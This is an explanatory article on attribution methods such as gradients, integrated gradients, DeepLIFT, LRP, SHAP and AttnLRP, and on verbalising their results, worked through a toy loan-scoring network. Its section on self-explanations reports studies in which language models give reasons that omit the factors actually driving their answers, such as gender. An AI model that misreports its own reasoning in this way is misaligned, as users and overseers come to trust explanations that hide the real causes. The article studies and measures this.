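# Converting neural network attributions into natural-language explanations

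## What it takes to explain a network's output in words

A neural network turns a list of numbers into an output, such as a credit score, a diagnosis or a label for a photograph, without giving a reason. One common way to explain the output has two steps. First, an attribution method assigns each input a number for its share in the output. Then a second procedure, which researchers call verbalisation, turns those numbers into sentences such as "The applicant's income raised the score." Verbalisation can be done by filling in templates, using fuzzy logic to match numbers to words like "high", or passing the numbers to a language model.

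Anyone who relies on a natural-language explanation of a network's output needs it to be both true of the network and understandable, and an explanation can be one without being the other.

### What a network computes

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a deep network as a collection of neurons in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The neurons between the inputs and the output are called hidden units. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples, measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight a little to reduce it.

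The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a popular choice for the nonlinear function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would amount to one large weighted sum.

A very small network can serve as an example. It scores loan applications from two inputs, income and debt, and has two hidden units, h1 and h2. For an applicant with income = 2 and debt = 1, the calculation runs as follows:

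- h1 = ReLU(income − debt) = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1
- h2 = ReLU(income + 2 × debt) = ReLU(2 + 2) = 4
- score = 3 × h1 + 0.5 × h2 = 3 + 2 = 5

This calculation from inputs to output is called the forward pass. Even when we can see every weight, it is hard to say how much the debt contributed to the score of 5, because debt lowers h1 and raises h2, and the score depends on both. Networks in practical use can have billions of weights, so reading them one by one does little to explain an output.

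### What an attribution is

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines attribution. Let F be the function that the network computes, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input and x′ a second input, called the baseline. An attribution of F(x) relative to x′ is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). For the loan network, the list has two entries, one for income and one for debt. Each entry is the relevance of its input, which is positive if the input counts for the output and negative if it counts against it.

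The baseline stands for the absence of whatever the input contains. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For a network that recognises objects, they use an all-black image. Some methods do without an explicit baseline, and some, such as those that work backward from the output with propagation rules, also give relevance to hidden units. When the inputs are pixels or words, software usually draws the attribution as a heatmap that colours each one by its relevance.

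### Why people ask for words

Many people cannot read heatmaps and bar charts, even though they look simple. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under EU data protection law, included plots made with SHAP, an attribution method that uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. One participant found them "too difficult for me", and another said they understood written text better than plots. Technical training only partly helps. The experts who tried the visual tool in *XALIGN* (2026) could see which features were important but struggled to work out why the model had made a particular prediction. They suggested adding a plain-language summary for users who do not know the methods.

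In some jobs the problem is time. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for accounts used to launder the proceeds of fraud. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. The classifier uses 280 features, such as the ratio of a customer's activity over the last 7 days to that over the last 180. SHAP computes how much each feature contributed to the score, and a language model turns the ten largest contributions into a short note for the analyst. (The classifier is a set of decision trees rather than a neural network, but attributions have the same form for both.) Analysts told the bank that the notes made their work less taxing. The share of alerts that proved correct also rose, from 61% under the old rule-based system to 89% under the new one, but this comparison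 doesn't isolate the effect of the notes.

Explanations in words are of little use, however, when the inputs have no names. Montavon and colleagues separate domains that people can make sense of, such as images and texts, from those they cannot, such as abstract vectors or undocumented input features. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that even in an image, a single pixel carries hardly any information about the decision, and that the usual rescaling of data before training can strip an input of its unit. The income of 2 in the loan network, for example, could mean two thousand euros a month or two standard deviations above the average, and a verbaliser needs the unit to describe it correctly. Somebody must therefore supply a vocabulary, such as names for groups of pixels, or units and normal ranges for sensor readings.

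The choice of vocabulary also depends on the audience. Practitioners who reviewed the explanations in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) preferred "73% of max speed" to a value in raw units, and 165 bar to 166.8 bar. A passage about what the SHAP values mean confused one reviewer who didn't know the method, and the developers removed the raw values. Words don't have to replace plots, since the clinicians in *CHiRPE* (2026) gave their highest ratings to plots combined with short written summaries.

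### The chain from network to reader

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, write the process down as two functions. An explainer e takes the input words W and the model m and returns an attribution, S = e(W, m). A verbaliser v takes the words and the attribution and returns a text, v(W, S). The model does not appear in the second function. A verbaliser of this kind works from the attribution alone, so it has no means of noticing that the attribution is wrong. With the reader added, the chain has four members:

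network → attribution → text → reader

When an explanation looks bad, the fault may lie in the network or in the attribution method. The network may be wrong, or right for a bad reason, and a good explanation will report that reason even though this may make the explanation look bad. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a picture of a cabbage butterfly where the attribution marked pixels on the leaf as well as the insect. The method may have made an error, or the network may have used the leaf as a clue. They found no experimental test that could cleanly separate faults in the network from faults in the attribution method.

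*Attribution faithfulness* is how well the attribution reflects what the network actually used. *Text faithfulness*, which Feldhus and colleagues call explainer-faithfulness, is how well the sentences report the attribution's sign, order and value. They had the language model GPT-3.5 describe attributions for film reviews in words, and in one case it wrote "bad premise" where the reviewer had written "good premise", a mistake that did not come from the attribution.

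A text can also reproduce every number correctly and still mislead. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) gives an example in which a model rates a loan applicant a good risk, with a SHAP value of +0.13 for the loan amount and −0.12 for the applicant's age. A reader of a list-like description that repeats these figures will probably take the plus sign to mean that the amount favoured the good rating. The paper's connected narrative of the same case shows that the amount pushed toward a bad rating, and that age was the strongest factor toward a good one.

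*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping plausibility separate from faithfulness. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

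Usefulness doesn't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the odd-looking heatmaps, even though the highlighting has no connection with the model's reasoning.

*Simulatability* is how well a person who sees an explanation can predict the network's output. Researchers often measure it as a gain, which is prediction accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. If people correctly predict 70% of a network's outputs without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest possible gain, which is 30 points in this example, to get 0.3. A value of 1 means that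 people predicted perfectly with the explanations, and a negative value means that the explanations made their predictions less accurate.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Take an invented sentence about the loan network, "Income raised the score and debt lowered it." It is plausible because it agrees with what most people believe about credit. If a faulty method had given income a relevance of +4 and debt a relevance of +1, the sentence would fail on text faithfulness because it gets the sign for debt wrong, and nobody who saw only the sentence would notice. If the method had given debt a negative relevance, the sentence would pass, and whether it was true of the network would depend entirely on the attribution. In both cases it does poorly on simulatability, because its reader cannot tell whether the score is 5 or 50, or how another unit of debt would change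 it.

### Explanations that a model writes about itself

Users can also ask a language model directly why it gave an answer. Its reply, called a self-explanation, may read exactly like a verbalised attribution, but it is not based on one. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that the model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process.

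Self-explanations can also be numerical. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write an importance score for every word of a film review. The scores did about as well on faithfulness tests as two standard attribution methods that delete words and record the change in the prediction, but they differed greatly from the results of both. They look like an attribution, but ChatGPT generated them as text rather than calculating them from its predictions.

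Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) show in *Walk the Talk?* that a model's explanation of its own answer can omit a factor that influenced it. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a line about character and skills. It picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations cited traits and skills (85%) and age (62%), but never gender. The researchers then swapped only the candidates' genders. If GPT-3.5 had chosen based on age and skills, it should still have favored the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead, it picked the woman, now the 54-year-old, in 70% of trials, and again never mentioned gender in its explanations.

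To measure such omissions in general, they compare two quantities for each concept in a question. The causal effect is how much the model's distribution of answers shifts when the concept is changed or removed. The explanation-implied effect is how often the model's explanations cite the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across concepts. In one medical question, about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32) but appeared in none of its explanations. Her vital signs had an effect of only 0.07 and appeared in nearly all of them. Across 30 medical questions, the correlations were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error. GPT-4o, itself one of the models under test, wrote the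 altered questions and sometimes made mistakes. The nurse example does not depend on this method, since swapping two words is enough to reveal the omission.

These models are now old, and results for newer ones are more favourable. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Other language models predicted each model's answer to a case slightly different from the one it had explained. The self-explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. They also helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own workings. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It cited a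 principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

It is unclear whether larger models will solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness, measured by whether a model's proposed edit to the input changes its answer, rises by 12 percentage points each time model size doubles. Mayne and colleagues found that results improved steadily with size in one open family of models but showed no clear trend among proprietary models.

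In the nurse case, an attribution over the words of the question would have included a score for "man" and a score for "woman". If those scores were large and the text did not mention them, anyone could find the omission by comparing the text with the scores. A self-explanation comes without scores, so the only way to find the omission is to experiment on the model. The comparison is still worth making when a language model writes the text from an attribution, because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn, the model can leave out or invent causes even when the attribution is faithful.

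## Computing relevance by working backward from the output

A backward attribution method starts from the network's output and passes a quantity back from each unit to the units that feed it, layer by layer, until every input has a number. Training uses the same kind of backward pass to compute how each weight affects the error, so the software already exists, and an attribution often takes little more computation than running the network once in each direction. The methods differ in what they pass back, and on the loan network some show that the applicant's debt raised the score while others show that it lowered the score.

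### Gradients and altered gradients

The gradient has one entry per input, ∂F/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay as they are. To compute it, software multiplies the rates along every path from the output back to the input and adds up the paths. A ReLU lets the rate through unchanged if its unit was active in the forward pass and blocks it otherwise. Both hidden units of the loan network are active, so the gradient is:

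- income: 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5
- debt: 3 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = −2

One more unit of debt would lower this applicant's score by two points. Once debt exceeds 2, however, h1 is zero, and further debt raises the score through h2. The gradient only measures how the score changes near the input.

It also measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that in a linear model the gradient is simply the list of weights, which is the same for every applicant. *Gradient times input* brings in the applicant's own values:

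Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Income gets 2 × 3.5 = +7 and debt gets 1 × (−2) = −2. They add up to 5, the score. In a ReLU network, the sum always matches the output if no unit has a bias (a constant added to its weighted sum).

Gradients miss an input's effect where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets no credit. Gradients can also jump. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). Gradient times input is zero just below x = 10 and slightly over 10 just above it, although the unit's output is still close to zero. The bias is assigned −10, which makes up the difference. In deep networks, the gradient can vary so erratically from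 one input to the next that heatmaps look like noise, a problem called gradient shattering.

Two early methods for images, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, change how the backward pass treats a ReLU. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the differences as follows:

- The ordinary gradient blocks the backward signal if the unit's input was negative in the forward pass.
- DeconvNet ignores the forward pass and blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative.
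- Guided backpropagation blocks it in both cases.

For another applicant, with income 1 and debt 2, the weighted sum in h1 is −1, so h1 is off. The gradient and guided backpropagation both give 0.5 for income and 1 for debt, but DeconvNet still sends the weight of 3 back through h1 and gives 3.5 and −2. If h1 instead lowered the score, with a weight of −3, the gradient for the first applicant would be −2.5 for income and 4 for debt. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation would both discard the −3 and give 0.5 and 1. Income would then appear to raise the score when it actually lowers it, so a verbaliser cannot rely on the signs in such heatmaps, even if they look sharp.

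### Measuring from a baseline

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids flat spots by following a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. It averages the gradient along the line and multiplies it by the distance that each input has moved:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets the full relevance of 1. The relevances always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off.

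The baseline decides what the numbers mean. For the applicant with income 2 and debt 1, three baselines give three attributions:

- No income and no debt (0, 0): income +7, debt −2, sum 5.
- The same debt but no income (0, 1): income +4, debt 0, sum 4.
- The same income but no debt (2, 0): income 0, debt −2, sum −2.

An input that equals its baseline always gets zero. With the baseline (2, 0), "Debt lowered the score by 2" is correct as a comparison with a debt-free applicant on the same income, but "Income had no effect" would be misleading, since income gets zero only because the baseline already includes it. Black pixels also get zero when the baseline is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal. For text, they replace each word with a vector of zeros, although no real text has that form.

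DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also uses a baseline, which they call the reference, but needs only one backward pass. The software first runs the network on the reference and stores the value of every unit. If t is a unit's value and t⁰ its reference value, the method distributes the difference Δt = t − t⁰ among the unit's inputs so that their contributions add up to Δt. Dividing a contribution by the input's own difference gives a multiplier, which plays the part of a gradient over a finite step:

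m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

Multipliers combine like gradients, so the software multiplies them along each path and adds the products. For a ReLU or another function with a single input, the *Rescale* rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx, the change in output from the reference divided by the change in input. Because the change in input can span the ReLU's flat region, a unit can pass on relevance even where its gradient is zero. With a zero reference, both ReLUs in the loan network have a multiplier of 1, and the relevance scores are again +7 and −2.

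The Rescale rule can hide inputs that cancel each other. For a network that computes the smaller of two numbers, it gives all the credit to the smaller one, as integrated gradients does, though both matter. A second rule, *RevealCancel*, treats positive and negative contributions separately. It measures the effect of each when added first and when added after the other, then averages the two. In h1, income contributes +2 to the weighted sum and debt contributes −1. Adding income first raises h1 from 0 to 2, and adding it after debt raises h1 from 0 to 1, so its average effect is 1.5. Adding debt first has no effect because the ReLU is already at zero, and adding it after income lowers h1 by 1, so its average effect is −0.5. Multiplied by the weight of 3, these effects become +4.5 and −1.5. The other unit, h2, adds +1 to each, which brings the totals to +5.5 for income and −0.5 for debt.

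### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP in 2015. LRP starts by setting the relevance of the output unit to the output itself. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, and each of those adds up what it receives. If no unit adds or loses anything, the total is the same in every layer:

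F(x) = … = Σₖ Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ

This is the conservation property. Here k runs over the units of one layer, j over the layer below and i over the inputs.

Conservation by itself says very little about the explanation. Spreading the output evenly over all pixels satisfies it, and so does giving everything to the first pixel, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, observe. What matters is the rule for dividing relevance. Write xⱼ for the value of unit j, wⱼₖ for its weight to unit k, and zⱼₖ = xⱼwⱼₖ for its contribution to k. The *basic rule* divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

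Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σₗ zₗₖ) Rₖ

If unit k has a bias, the denominator includes it, and the bias takes a share of the relevance. In the loan network, the calculation goes as follows:

- The score of 5 splits into 3 for h1 and 2 for h2.
- The contributions to h1 are +2 from income and −1 from debt, with a sum of 1. Income gets 2/1 × 3 = +6 and debt gets −1/1 × 3 = −3.
- The contributions to h2 are 2 from each, with a sum of 4. Each gets 2/4 × 2 = +1.
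- In total, income gets +7 and debt −2.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP with the basic rule reduces to gradient times input whenever the network's nonlinear functions consist of straight pieces, as ReLUs do, which is why the two methods gave the same numbers. Because the gradient is noisy in deep networks, the basic rule's results are noisy too. The rule also breaks down numerically when the contributions to a unit cancel and the denominator approaches zero.

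The *epsilon rule* adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ / (Σₗ zₗₖ + ε × sign(Σₗ zₗₖ)) × Rₖ

Some relevance now disappears, most of all from units whose inputs nearly cancel. With ε = 1 in the hidden layer, h1 loses half its relevance and h2 loses a fifth. Income gets +3.8 and debt −0.7, so only 3.1 of the score of 5 reaches the inputs. This ε is far larger than usual; Samek and colleagues used 0.001 in a network that answers questions about pictures. When the loss is noticeable, a text that reports relevances as percentages of the score must account for the missing part.

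The *gamma rule* favours positive contributions. It replaces every weight w by w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero if not, and then proceeds as in the basic rule. As γ grows, the relevance of debt moves from −2 at γ = 0 through 0 at γ = 1 towards +1. That limit is the *positive-weights-only rule*, also known as the z⁺ rule:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (xⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σₗ xₗwₗₖ⁺) Rₖ

All of h1's relevance now goes to income, and h2 still gives 1 each to income and debt, so income ends with +4 and debt with +1. The more general alpha-beta rule scales the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-weights-only rule if the inputs are not negative.

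Samek and colleagues defend the preference for positive contributions in image networks, where the effect of a single pixel is hard to establish and a region matters more than the sign of each pixel in it. For a verbaliser, this preference is a serious limitation. If the output is positive, the positive-weights-only rule never returns a negative relevance, so its scores cannot show that an input counted against the output. Bach and colleagues had warned that they considered such decompositions, in which every input takes the sign of the prediction, unrealistic for many classification problems.

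### The comparison behind each rule

The LRP rules were largely heuristic at first. Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition, which derives several of them from a first-order Taylor expansion. The expansion approximates a function by its value at a nearby point plus the gradient there times the distance. If the function is zero at that point, called a root point, only the gradient terms remain, one for each input, and these can serve as relevances.

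A good root point for a whole deep network is hard to find, so the method expands each unit separately. It treats the relevance of unit k as the unit's value times a constant cₖ. Input j then receives

(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) × wⱼₖ × cₖ

where x̃ is the root point. For h1 in the loan network, c is 3, and the candidate root points are the applicants whose income equals their debt. Each rule compares the real applicant, with income 2 and debt 1, with a different one of them:

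| Rule | Root point (income, debt) | Income's share of h1 | Debt's share of h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | +6 | −3 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (⅔, ⅔) | +4 | −1 |
| Positive weights only | (1, 1) | +3 | 0 |
| Squared weights | (1.5, 1.5) | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The two results for debt differ because they compare the applicant with different people. The applicant's debt lowered h1 relative to somebody who has neither income nor debt. The other comparison is with somebody who has the same debt and just enough income to match it, so only income differs and it receives all the relevance.

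The last row shows the nearest root point, which gives a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squares of the weights. For h2, however, the nearest root has a debt of −0.6, which no applicant can have. Montavon and colleagues therefore restrict the search to possible inputs. For non-negative inputs, this gives the positive-weights-only rule. For pixels, which have a lowest and a highest value, it gives a variant called the box rule.

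They tested conservation on a network that gave a score of 100 to pictures containing a digit from 0 to 3 and a score of 0 to all others. When they expanded the whole network at once around an approximate nearest root, the sum of the relevances differed from the output by 24.5 on average. With deep Taylor decomposition, the average difference was 0.0. A correct total does not prove that the shares are right, because spreading the output evenly over all pixels also gives a correct total.

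### Shapley values and SHAP

The simplest way to compute attributions without a backward pass is to remove one input at a time and rerun the network. Setting income to zero lowers the loan score from 5 to 1, and setting debt to zero raises it from 5 to 7, so this leave-one-out method attributes +4 to income and −2 to debt. These attributions sum to 2 rather than to the original score of 5, because the effect of each input depends on whether the other is present.

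Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this dependence by adding the inputs one by one in every possible order. For n inputs, the relevance of input i is the average of its effect over all n! orders:

Rᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over orders of [F(inputs up to and including i) − F(inputs before i)]

The inputs not yet added stay at the baseline. The loan network has two orders:

- Income first: the score goes from 0 to 7, then debt brings it down to 5. Income gets +7, debt −2.
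- Debt first: the score goes from 0 to 1, then income brings it up to 5. Income gets +4, debt +1.

The average is +5.5 for income and −0.5 for debt. In this small network, the two orders give the same results as the basic rule and the positive-weights-only rule, and the average matches the result of RevealCancel, which Shrikumar and colleagues designed to approximate Shapley values.

| Method, with a zero baseline where it needs one | Income | Debt | Sentence about debt |
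|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, basic LRP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT with Rescale | +7 | −2 | "Debt lowered the score." |
| LRP with γ = 1 | +5 | 0 | "Debt made no difference." |
| LRP with positive weights only | +4 | +1 | "Debt raised the score." |
| Shapley values, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | +5.5 | −0.5 | "Debt lowered the score slightly." |

Every pair sums to 5, and every sentence reports its attribution correctly. A verbaliser needs the method and the baseline, as well as the numbers, to identify which comparison the numbers represent. A careful text will state that comparison: "Compared with an applicant who has the same income and no debt, the score is 2 points lower."

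The number of orders grows so fast that computing exact Shapley values is impractical for large inputs. The network's output depends only on which inputs are present, not on the order in which they were added, so n inputs require 2ⁿ runs. That is about 4,000 runs for 12 inputs and more than a million for 20. Sundararajan and colleagues note that even a single order takes 10,000 runs for a picture of 100 × 100 pixels. They also suspect that mixtures of input and baseline, which may look like nothing in the training data, distort the results.

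SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of combinations of present and absent inputs and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. To make an input absent, the software usually substitutes values from a set of background examples. The result has the form

F(x) = base value + Σᵢ Rᵢ

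where the base value is the average output over the background examples. A SHAP value thus describes a difference from a typical case. If the background consisted of one applicant with income 1 and debt 1, the base value would be 1.5. Income would get all of the remaining 3.5 and debt would get zero, because both applicants owe the same.

Much of the work on verbalisation starts from SHAP for practical reasons. KernelSHAP needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on decision trees as well as networks. It returns one signed number for each named feature, in the units of the output, which is easy to put into a sentence. But it gives no information about hidden units. For this reason, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats SHAP and the backward methods as complementary, with SHAP explaining what each input adds relative to a baseline and a backward method explaining how relevance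 travels through the network.

### Transformers

Language models and many recent image models are transformers, which the rules above do not fully cover. A transformer represents a text as one vector per token, a word or piece of a word. In an attention layer, the new vector for token j is a weighted average of value vectors V from the tokens it can draw on:

Oⱼ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢ, with A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

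The attention weights A come from comparing a query vector for token j with a key vector for each token i, where Q and K are the matrices of these vectors and d is the vectors' dimension. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. LRP's rules assume that values pass through fixed weights, but attention weights depend on the input. The softmax and the normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector by its own spread, are also difficult for LRP to handle.

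An early approach, used by Ali and colleagues in 2022 in a method known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. All relevance then flows through the values and none reaches the queries or keys, so the resulting attribution cannot show why the network attended to one token rather than another.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) sends relevance through the whole attention layer. It derives a rule that splits the relevance of a product evenly between its two factors. Shapley values with a zero baseline give the same split, since the product is zero if either factor is missing. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and −4. The output is 3 − 1 = 2, and we assume its relevance is also 2. CP-LRP assigns relevance of +3 and −1 to the two values. AttnLRP assigns +1.5 and −0.5 to the values, and the same amounts to the two attention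 weights.

The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax. With zᵢ for the score of token i, Aᵢ for its weight and R(Aᵢ) for the relevance of that weight, the AttnLRP rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ × Σⱼ R(Aⱼ))

Scores of about 1.1 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The first score then gets 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1), or about 0.82, and the second gets 0. The missing 0.18 goes to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by noting that softmax produces equal positive weights even when all scores are zero, so its inputs cannot fully account for its outputs. The remaining relevance is split evenly between queries and keys.

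Normalisation layers use a simpler rule that passes relevance through unchanged. A direct linear approximation would let the bias absorb about 99% of the relevance. Ali and colleagues avoided this by treating the spread as a constant, which gives the identity rule, and Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from deep Taylor decomposition. The rule also applies to activation functions with one input and one output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of LRP for transformers left out the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers.

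With the even split, the relevance each input receives can depend on how the network groups a multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the last factor gets a relevance of 12 and the others get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the first factor gets 12 instead. The function is the same, and removing any factor changes the output by 24 in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues had already found that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two ReLU networks with identical outputs, whereas integrated gradients depends only on the function. A sentence that names the most important input may therefore reflect how a programmer arranged the calculation.

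You et al. also criticise the softmax rule because a linear approximation can miss the large effect of removing a token whose score is large but similar to the others. Faithfulness tests give mixed results. AttnLRP does better when researchers delete tokens in order of relevance, but CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out.

Another gap concerns word order, which a transformer gets from a separate signal, the positional encoding. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting LRP* that when a model adds this encoding to the token vectors at the input, ignoring the encoding's relevance violates conservation. Their method, PA-LRP, divides the relevance of the sum between token and position in proportion to their contributions. For rotary encodings, which many current language models use to rotate queries and keys in every layer, it assigns relevance to the rotations. PA-LRP then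 adds up only the positive parts, so a token's final score leaves out negative relevance. To report reasons against an output, a verbaliser would have to use the signed values from before this step.

Other recent work makes the rules easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to the elementary operations the software records during the forward pass, so a new architecture does not need its own layer rules. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes relevance for forecasting models in one backward pass by multiplying the input by a modified gradient.

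Researchers still disagree about how to propagate relevance through attention. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) propagates it through the softmax because each softmax output depends on all the attention scores. *Playing the Network Backward*, published the same month, holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does. It reinterprets gradients and the alpha-beta rule as strategies in a game between two players who move backward through the network, and derives new settings from the game. One of these settings, a temperature, controls whether relevance is concentrated on the dominant paths or spread more widely.

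### Choosing a method

For a model with a few named inputs, exact Shapley values are practical to compute and keep the signs needed for a text explanation. With hundreds of inputs, the choice is between a sampled estimate such as KernelSHAP and a backward method. Integrated gradients suits any network with usable gradients and a sensible baseline, and requires no layer-specific rules. Where no single baseline is obvious, users can average the results over several. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used multiple shuffled versions of each sequence as baselines and averaged the DeepLIFT results.

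Image networks with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole picture, usually need a mix of LRP rules. Samek and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for the upper layers, the gamma or alpha-beta rule for the lower convolutional layers and the box rule for the pixels. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest trying a rule that uses only positive weights in every hidden layer, since it has no parameter to tune. This is reasonable for a heatmap, but a text that must give reasons for and against a prediction needs a rule that assigns both positive and negative relevance.

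LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, multiply a signal by a gate that controls how much of it passes. Samek and colleagues advise giving all of the relevance to the signal, because the gate acts like a weight. This is closer to CP-LRP than to AttnLRP, which splits the relevance evenly. For transformers, AttnLRP is the natural choice when the explanation must cover queries, keys and hidden units. CP-LRP is simpler and may be enough when the question concerns only the input tokens. Achtibat and colleagues added the gamma rule for vision transformers, whose heatmaps are otherwise noisy, but found no visible noise in language models.

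Users must also decide which output to explain. Classifiers often end with a function that converts scores into probabilities, and this can distort attributions. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which a single input of 50 gets a relevance of 0.5, but two inputs of 100 get only 0.25 each because the probability cannot rise above 1. They therefore explain the score before the final function. To explain why the network chose one class over the others, they subtract each input's average contribution to all classes from its contribution to the chosen class.

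For large models, the choice of method often depends on how much computation it needs. An LRP attribution takes one backward pass and one or two forward passes, however long the text. Methods that remove tokens one at a time need a forward pass for each token, and KernelSHAP needed so much computation that Achtibat and colleagues ran it only on vision transformers. Backward methods need more memory, because the software must store or recompute the values of the hidden units. They also require access to the network's weights, so they cannot be used on models available only through a provider's interface. Companies should also check whether they may use LRP, because it is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, according to the licence note of LXT, the software library for AttnLRP.

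## Testing whether an attribution reflects the network

The four attributions of the loan score differ on the effect of the applicant's debt. Developers can check such numbers against the network before turning them into sentences. Nobody knows the correct attribution for a trained network, so developers check indirectly, by changing the inputs, the weights or the training data and seeing whether the result matches what the attribution implies.

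### Deleting inputs

In a deletion test, software replaces the inputs with a neutral value one at a time, starting with the highest relevance, and records the output after each step. If the attribution reflects what the network used, the output should drop quickly. The software then repeats the test starting with the lowest relevance, and the output should stay high for as long as possible. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) applies this test to image classifiers by dividing each picture into 196 patches and setting them to zero. Its faithfulness score is the area under the second output curve minus the area under the first. Random orderings score about zero on average, so an attribution that scores near zero fails the test.

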